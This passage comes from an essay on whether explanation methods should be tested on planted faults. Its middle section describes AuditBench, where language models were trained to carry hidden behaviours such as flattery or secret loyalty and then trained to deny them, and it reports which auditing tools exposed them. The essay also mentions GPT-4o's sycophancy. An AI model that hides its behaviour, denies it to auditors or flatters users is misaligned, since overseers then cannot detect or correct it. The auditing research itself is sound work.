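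They had a similar experience with a spurious signal that nobody had planted. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space. The researchers later showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed the problem, because it was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. But they already knew the answer by then, which makes the baseline look somewhat better than it would have for someone starting afresh. Autoencoder features also come with ready-made descriptions for some public models, a practical advantage that accuracy scores do not measure.

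### Ranking the training texts

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* showed that ranking training points also works for language models. The influence formula needs only a loss for each training example, and the loss of a text is well defined. The label-flipping test cannot be used on pretraining data, because a pretraining text has no separate label to flip.

The nearest equivalent is to plant false statements. An experimenter could mix a few hundred documents containing an invented fact into the training data, ask the model about it, and check whether the ranking places those documents first. The obvious baseline is a search for the invented name, which would find most of them without any gradients. A fair test would need documents that cause the answer without sharing its words, such as examples that teach the model a habit. Self-influence would be a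 poor substitute because it flags texts whose content the model could learn only from that one source, and these include rare but correct facts as well as errors.

Such a test also requires access to the training data, so it suits developers and researchers who work with open models. An auditor who has only the finished model needs another kind of planted fault.

### A hidden behaviour as the planted fault

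In the newer form of the test, researchers train a language model to behave badly in a specific way and conceal it, and an auditor tries to identify the behaviour. This resembles planting triggers in image classifiers, except that the auditor has to identify a behavioural tendency instead of an image patch. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench*, while earlier work had produced only a handful.

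They started from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, a thousand times as many as Pythia-70M. They planted 14 behaviours, each in two ways. Some of the behaviours appear in many replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, and others only in certain contexts, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as something evaluators had observed in the model.

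Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to admit it. They collected prompts that had led to admissions and rewrote the replies to remove them. The milder treatment trained the model on the rewritten replies. The stronger one, called KTO, also trained it to avoid the original admissions. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, which makes 56 models.

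The auditor was itself a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in each condition it received one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. Each tool had 16 attempts at each model, or 896 in all. These are some of the overall success rates:

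| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts written by a helper model | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | No | 53.2 |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with the helper | No | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without the helper | No | 34.5 to 35.0 |
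| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The best tools were more elaborate ways of questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that work with the model's internals. "Activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words, did fairly well, as did a form of steering that pushes the activations towards those of a model about to confess. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which reads the model's likely next word from a middle layer, helped much on any type of model.

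How the behaviour was planted affected the success rate more than most tools did. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference, and tools that helped on easy models often did harm on those with stronger concealment training. The plain-text technique also led because of the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 82.6 to 86.6 percent of attempts. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will probably produce something similar when asked to continue a text. The technique may therefore recover the training data more than the behaviour, and if a fault arose by accident, the training data would contain no such documents.

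The result for sparse autoencoders also depends on how the researchers used them. The tool showed the auditor the strongest features on 50 general questions. If a model favours one country only in conversations about foreign policy, those questions may never activate features related to that country, just as explanations of radiographs without a tag may not reveal that a model relies on the tag. The tool also returned the strongest features at each token, with a filter for coherent themes, but did not select them by their effect on the suspicious behaviour.

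The auditing agent caused part of the failure. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers scored their output directly, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents used such tools too little, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People had the same trouble with the concept displays in the study of block animals. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

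The scoring does not penalise false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the auditor knows that it has to find one, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. An auditor that guessed "flattery" every time would sometimes succeed. Adding models with no planted behaviour, and asking the auditor to identify them, would show how often a tool leads it to report a behaviour that isn't there. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training, so the results for models with that training may be slightly too favourable.

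### Old problems and a new one

Of the three problems, the spurious signal carries over to language models most easily. The old definition applies unchanged when a developer trains a classifier on top of a language model, as Marks and colleagues did. It can also describe some chatbot faults, such as deferring to users, which is one of the behaviours in AuditBench. If a model changes its answer to a factual question because the user has mentioned an opinion, the opinion is a spurious signal, as the hospital tag was. A tester can measure this in the same way, by asking each question with and without the opinion and counting how many answers change.

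The problem of poor performance on a subgroup still applies to large language models, but more loosely. For example, a model that behaves badly only in conversations about one country fails on a subgroup of prompts. But measuring worst-group accuracy requires predefined groups and answers that are right or wrong, and conversations have neither. Slice discovery is hard to apply for a similar reason, because it starts from a list of known errors.

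Of the three problems, wrong labels fit large language models least well, because pretraining has no labels in the ordinary sense. They remain a problem for labelled datasets such as CoLA. The closest equivalent in language models is perhaps the planted documents in AuditBench, which are false texts that change what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data, so researchers could use it to test whether a ranking of training texts picks out the ones responsible for a given reply.

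The hidden behaviours differ from all three problems in two ways. First, the model's replies can mislead the auditor. A model trained to hide its flattery may deny it, which a bird classifier that relies on the background can't do. Second, many of the behaviours are not errors in Adebayo's formal sense, which compares an output with a true label. AuditBench includes a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare, and whether this counts as a fault depends on what its developer wanted, which no dataset can settle.

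It therefore seems best to treat concealed behaviour as a fourth problem rather than a modern version of the other three. Sparse autoencoders raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 24.4 to 76.0 percent but hardly helped the auditor in AuditBench, which supports this distinction. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models, the autoencoders and the readers all differed. Marks and colleagues also knew which decision they wanted to explain and could select the 67 features that affected it, while the auditor had to find the behaviour before it could look for the features that caused it. Giving the auditor a suspected behaviour and the features with the largest effect on it would show how much of the gap comes from having to find the behaviour first.

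## Should a new method have to pass these tests before publication?

Few inventors of explanation methods have tested them on more than one of the three faults. Journals and conferences could change this by requiring the tests for publication, though the strictness of the requirement could vary widely. In the mildest version, authors would have to run the tests and report the results, good or bad. In a stricter version, the method would also have to beat a simple baseline on at least one fault. In the strictest, reviewers would have to reject any method that fails.

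Suppose a new method is no better than an edge detector at finding a planted hospital tag and no better than training loss at ranking wrong labels, but slightly better than a confusion matrix at picking out a failing subgroup. If the rule is only to report all test results, its inventors can publish it along with the two poor results. They can also publish it if it has to beat only one baseline. If reviewers reject every method that fails a test, hardly anyone will hear of it.

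*Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* recommends testing a new method against the canonical problems when it is introduced, and carefully benchmarking existing methods too. The slides set no pass mark and give no advice to reviewers. Other critics want better baselines or offer checklists, but none of those discussed below proposes rejecting a paper because its method failed a test for one of these faults.

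Both of the stricter rules can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a method is exactly as good as the baseline on all three faults, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a win by luck. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one win is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14 percent. It rises to $1-0.95^{30}$, or about 79 percent, if researchers try ten versions of the method and report the best. A rule that requires success on every fault can instead reject a method that works. If a method works on all three, and each experiment is large enough to show this 80 percent of the time, the chance that it passes all of them is only $0.8^3$, or 51 percent, again assuming independence.

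### What reviewers ask for now

The main outlets' general rules do not require any specific test for explanation methods. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It also tells them not to reject work merely because it sets no new benchmark record. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as limitations, reproducibility and statistical significance, but they may answer "no" if they give a reason. ICML, another large conference, asked reviewers on its 2025 review form whether the evidence supported the claims and whether the evaluation suited the problem.

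Reviewers can therefore object to an untested claim about debugging under the existing rules. Authors who claim that their heat maps help developers find faults need evidence, and results on planted faults would be one way to provide it.

### Many methods, few common tests

A common complaint is that new explanation methods appear faster than anyone compares them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected 617 papers on explanations from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for *Position*, an ICML paper arguing that the field should put foundations before ad hoc methods. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. The main contribution was a new method in 77 percent of the papers. Only 11 percent claimed a user study, and 11 percent claimed a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve.

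Other figures from the same survey partly contradict the complaint. About 74 percent of the papers claimed to compare their work with existing methods, and 76 percent claimed a concrete benefit, such as debugging models or identifying spurious correlations. But the survey did not measure whether the papers ran the same comparisons, which matters more here. If ten papers each compare a new method with two older ones, on data that the authors chose themselves, readers still can't rank the ten new methods.

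The survey's results also depend on how well the language model read the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 percent). With such a small sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 percent. Such errors hardly affect the finding that most papers propose new methods. They matter more for rare features, because the 12 percent error rate is as large as the share of papers with a user study. User studies are fairly easy to recognise, though, so the error rate on that question was probably lower.

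Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc methods, about 70 percent of them academics. Eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. When choosing a method, 18 looked for easy implementation or good documentation and 16 for popularity, while only ten mentioned rigorous research. The 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques.

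Common test results would give these people a better basis for choosing a method. It is less certain that they would use the results, because many of them chose methods for convenience and popularity. Most of them (26 of 34) also said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey, and someone who has not checked an explanation can easily be satisfied with a wrong one.

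### Examples that flatter the method

A plausible picture can mislead even a careful author. Morcos and Leavitt describe how this happens with heat maps in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 workshop paper. Gradient methods emphasise edges, which people naturally notice, so the maps tend to look sensible whether or not they reflect what the model does. A researcher who inspects maps by eye may then unintentionally select the convincing ones.

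Their other case is a neuron that researchers found in a language model in 2017. It seemed to track whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment, and it became a well-known example of a network component that people could understand. When other researchers removed it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed, which showed that the network did not depend on the neuron even though the neuron responded to sentiment.

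Morcos and Leavitt recommend turning such intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They start with the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function, which nobody can refute because nobody knows what would count against it. A better version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the loss will grow with how selectively those neurons respond. They also offer a rival prediction that if the network spreads the information over many neurons, removing the corresponding combination should do more damage than removing single neurons.

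One can improve a claim about debugging in the same way. "Our heat maps reveal what a model relies on" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "On tagged radiographs, our heat maps give the tag a larger share of the total score for models that use it than for models that ignore it, and this difference is larger than with plain gradient maps." Checking this requires models whose reliance on the tag is known, which a planted fault provides.

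A shared test also makes it harder for researchers to choose a measure that favors their own method. Casper and colleagues compared nine feature synthesis methods on a common benchmark. The methods would probably have looked better if each had appeared in a separate paper with its own triggers and definition of success.

### What a debugging claim should have to show

Explanation methods could usefully be treated as diagnostic tests. A blood-sugar test measures only one aspect of a patient's health, and doctors trust it because researchers have measured how often it is wrong. An explanation method could likewise count as only a possible diagnostic until somebody has tested it on a specific use, such as detecting that a classifier recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. Success there would not make it a general debugging tool, because it might still miss a model's reliance on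 the absence of an object, which is harder to see in a picture.

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still be useless to the reader, but papers often confuse these two properties. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat automatic scores as hypotheses and check whether people do the task better with better-scoring explanations. One reason for caution is that the method with the best automatic score helped people least in the first dog-breed study.

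An explanation method that cannot detect a fault may still help to fix it, so the need to repair models does not justify making these tests compulsory for every method. A tester might discover that a network uses a hospital tag by pasting the tag onto other images, and then use training-point ranking to find the training images responsible. Developers can also repair a model without any explanation, as group DRO demonstrates. The case for compulsory tests does apply to methods that their inventors recommend for detecting faults, since these should detect at least some.

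A new method should also detect faults that people would otherwise miss. *Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* begins with a Go player who looked for weaknesses in the program AlphaGo by playing against it "in the morning, afternoon, all time". He found a big one without using an explanation method. Trying many inputs and watching what happens is slow, but it works, so it should be one of the baselines. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a case in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering language models' behaviour.

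### A checklist instead of a fixed test

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions for a paper on explanations, rather than asking every author to test for the three faults. Does the paper define its goal precisely? Could an experiment refute its claims? Does it test whether the explanations match the model's behaviour? Does it describe a concrete use? Do the intended users try the method in a realistic setting or a validated substitute for one?

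They believe that researchers can meet each criterion, because earlier papers have, but they do not expect one paper to meet them all. They say they don't want a pause in the development of methods. They mainly criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, and they exempt work on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, his own account of the project, Srinivas (2026) is even less strict. He writes that lacking some of the five elements does not make a paper bad, and that the authors' own papers do not necessarily have them all. Falsifiability may be an exception. He advises authors to consider removing any claim that nobody could easily refute.

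The checklist is stricter than testing for the three faults in that it includes tests with real users, but less strict in that authors choose the task. They could meet all five criteria with a narrow task on which their method happens to do well. Readers would then know that the method works on that task, but not how it compares with a method tested on a different one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. This might achieve more than a compulsory test. At present, a team that spends a year training faulty and sound models for others to use may get less credit than a team with a new heat map. If reviewers rewarded the first team, later authors could download its models and run the tests with little effort. Without shared models, small groups would struggle to meet a testing requirement.

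### Objections to compulsory tests

Many explanation methods are used for purposes other than finding faults. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where researchers use importance scores to identify the parts of a genomic sequence that seem responsible for producing a protein. The scores suggest which hypotheses to investigate, though they don't prove the connection. Other researchers look for the neurons a language model uses to copy text. This work may have no immediate practical use, but it can reveal the limits of current models and lead to better designs.

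It makes little sense to require a method built for biological sequences to find mislabelled photographs, but it can be tested on the task it was built for. If a laboratory can investigate only ten regions of a sequence, a researcher could plant a known signal in artificial sequences and count how often the method ranks it among the top ten. Spurious signals matter to biologists too, because a method that highlights a quirk of how the data were collected would waste laboratory time.

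Madsen and colleagues also value explanations for revealing biases that nobody thought to measure. In one of their examples, a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with programming experience. In another, applicants for a clerk's job were rejected unless they mentioned polishing floors. A planted tag poorly imitates biases this unexpected. But these cases are weak evidence for explanation methods, because investigators uncovered them, and Madsen and colleagues do not say that an explanation method helped.

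Strict requirements could stop an idea before anyone knows what it is good for. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning went from unfashionable to highly popular almost overnight in 2022. He worries that he could do harm by steering people away from topics that later prove important, and prefers to judge research "claim by claim". He wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way".

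His list of neglected subjects that later flourished is less persuasive than it looks, because it leaves out those that people neglected for good reason. But early methods can be valuable even when they fail. Morcos and Leavitt note that some researchers who exposed flaws in heat maps went on to design better ones, and that others then found serious limitations in those. If reviewers had rejected the flawed methods, nobody could have learned from them. This is a good argument against rejecting methods that fail the tests, but not against reporting the results, which would only reveal the flaws sooner.

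Potts is not against measurement either. He points out that Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet, and urges researchers to make more concrete improvements like this. Their classifier beat a baseline on a measured task, though the task did not test for any of the three faults. This suggests that a test of usefulness need not come from a fixed list.

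Potts acknowledges that such results are missing in some cases. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. According to Potts, people noticed this from its behaviour, and the developers fixed it by improving its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. Adversarial testing is therefore a natural baseline for any method meant to find hidden faults, as it was in AuditBench.

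Another worry is that authors would tune their methods to the tests, but the evidence on this is somewhat reassuring. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers about evaluation in machine learning, reports that a decade of reusing popular test sets has caused little or no overfitting, both on ImageNet and in more than 100 public classification competitions. Models that did better on the old test images generally did better on new ones too.

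A method could also be tuned to one type of planted fault. One that simply highlighted printed letters would do well on every tagged radiograph but would be useless for a blurred background, and testing it on new tagged radiographs would not expose the problem. Test organisers would need to keep some types of fault secret and replace them regularly. They would also need to include models that do not use the letters, so that highlighting them would count as a false alarm.

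Liao and colleagues found that weak baselines were a recurring problem. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old technique outperformed all the newer methods in the comparisons they cite, and in information retrieval a method from 2004 beat every neural method developed up to 2019. Researchers proposing newer methods had apparently put less effort into tuning the old ones than their own. For explanation methods, a rule that specified the baseline and required equal tuning could be more valuable than one that specified the fault. The TracIn experiments, for example, lacked the obvious comparison with training loss.

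A fixed list of tests would also become outdated. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 31 percent of the papers were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19 percent were about mechanistic interpretability. Less than 3 percent were about data attribution, which includes training-point ranking and is best suited to finding wrong labels. A compulsory test with wrong labels would therefore suit very few new papers. The community could revise the list, perhaps by adding a test for concealed behaviour, but every revision makes it harder to compare new methods with old ones.

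Finally, a method can be useful despite failing one of the tests. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomised-weight test, but its maps responded to the hospital tag. If reviewers had required methods to pass the randomised-weight test, they would have rejected one with some value for detecting the fault that the deck lists first. Reporting test results also avoids this problem, because readers can see which test a method failed and decide whether it matters to them.

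### Is ImageNet a good model?

The call for canonical problems reflects a hope that explanation research could repeat the success of computer vision. Srinivas writes that everybody agreed that progress on ImageNet meant progress in computer vision, and he hopes explanation research will one day have a similar challenge. Moshkovitz and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer the objection that good methods usually come before good theory. Methods did come first in deep learning, but researchers there could see that predictions were improving. Explanation research has no such clear signal, so they expect more ad hoc methods to add to the confusion.

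The history of shared tests offers some support for requiring them. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues trace such tests to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Competitors received the same training data, and a neutral referee scored their programs. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now check an idea every hour. Small improvements became visible, though major breakthroughs remained rare.

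Raji and colleagues approve of benchmarks for concrete tasks such as these, but criticize benchmarks that are presented as measures of a general ability. They compare ImageNet to a children's-book museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. ImageNet's categories range from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach", and 45 percent of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. ImageNet measures how well a program sorts those pictures into those categories, which is much less than visual understanding.

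They also warn that a prominent benchmark can narrow a field's research. When chess became a standard test for AI in the 1960s, researchers concentrated on searching deep trees of possible moves and neglected other problems and approaches. If a tag in the corner of a picture became the standard test for explanations, researchers would have a similar incentive to work on methods that find small, visible objects. Methods that find diffuse signals such as blur are already scarce and might become scarcer.

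By these standards, the three canonical problems look better than an ImageNet for explanations would. Whether a method can reveal a model's reliance on a hospital tag, for example, is a narrow, practical question. Averaging the three scores and calling the result a measure of how well a method explains models would be a problem. Liao and colleagues give a reason to doubt general scores even in computer vision. Progress on ImageNet carried over to CIFAR-10's small photographs, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to be more accurate on CheXpert's chest X-rays.

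A single pass mark would be just as hard to defend. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80 percent accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Similarly, a method that finds 40 percent of planted faults could give a researcher useful leads with little downside, but a hospital could not rely on it to declare a model safe.

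The two fields also differ in a way that no choice of dataset can change. The people who built ImageNet could decide what a picture showed by looking at it, but people who build a test for explanations need to know what a network has learned. If they train the network realistically, they can't be sure what it relies on. They can make sure by forcing it to rely on a particular signal, but the network may then be unlike those that developers use.

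In image classification, researchers can try ideas without much care because the accuracy score will show which ones are bad. A score on planted faults is less reliable for this, so researchers who use one still need to ask how they might be fooling themselves and run the control experiment that would reveal it. A compulsory test could even make them less careful, if they and their reviewers came to treat a good score as sufficient evidence that a method works.

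### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides partly agree, since the critics of current practice do not ask for a ban on methods that fail, and Potts, who defends the field, wants researchers to produce concrete results. Most of the objections are much weaker if the requirement depends on what a paper claims. Researchers who say that their method helps people debug models would report how it performs on the fault it is meant to find, and compare this with results from a simple baseline and from a model without the fault. Researchers with other aims would say that they have not tested the method for debugging.

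A rule requiring these tests would fail if authors could avoid it with vague wording. Srinivas observes that they commonly justify their work by citing "high-stakes critical applications" or users' trust, but seldom demonstrate either. Reviewers would have to treat these statements as claims and ask authors to support or remove them.

The remaining dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. *Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* equates understanding a model with being able to debug it. For anyone who accepts this, a method that nobody has tried on a faulty model is untested. Madsen and colleagues, like Potts, also value understanding that has no immediate use, so they see debugging as one application among several. More experiments on planted faults will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the experiments should measure.

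They also differ on whether everyone should use the same tests. A common list lets readers compare methods, while tests tailored to a task are more informative for a particular user. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because tasks and users vary too much, yet their list of open problems includes finding the "Imagenet" of their field. If the methods that did best on the common tests also did best on the tailored ones, there would be little reason not to use the common list, but there is little evidence so far on whether they do.

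The remaining question is when to test. People who want to protect early ideas would publish first and let others find the flaws, as happened with heat maps. How much harm this does depends on how quickly users abandon a refuted method. Morcos and Leavitt point out that researchers applied heat maps widely in medical imaging, and in the survey of 34 users, popularity attracted more people to a method than rigorous research did. If that is typical, a flawed method can stay in use long after it is refuted, so it would be better to include the test results in the first paper.
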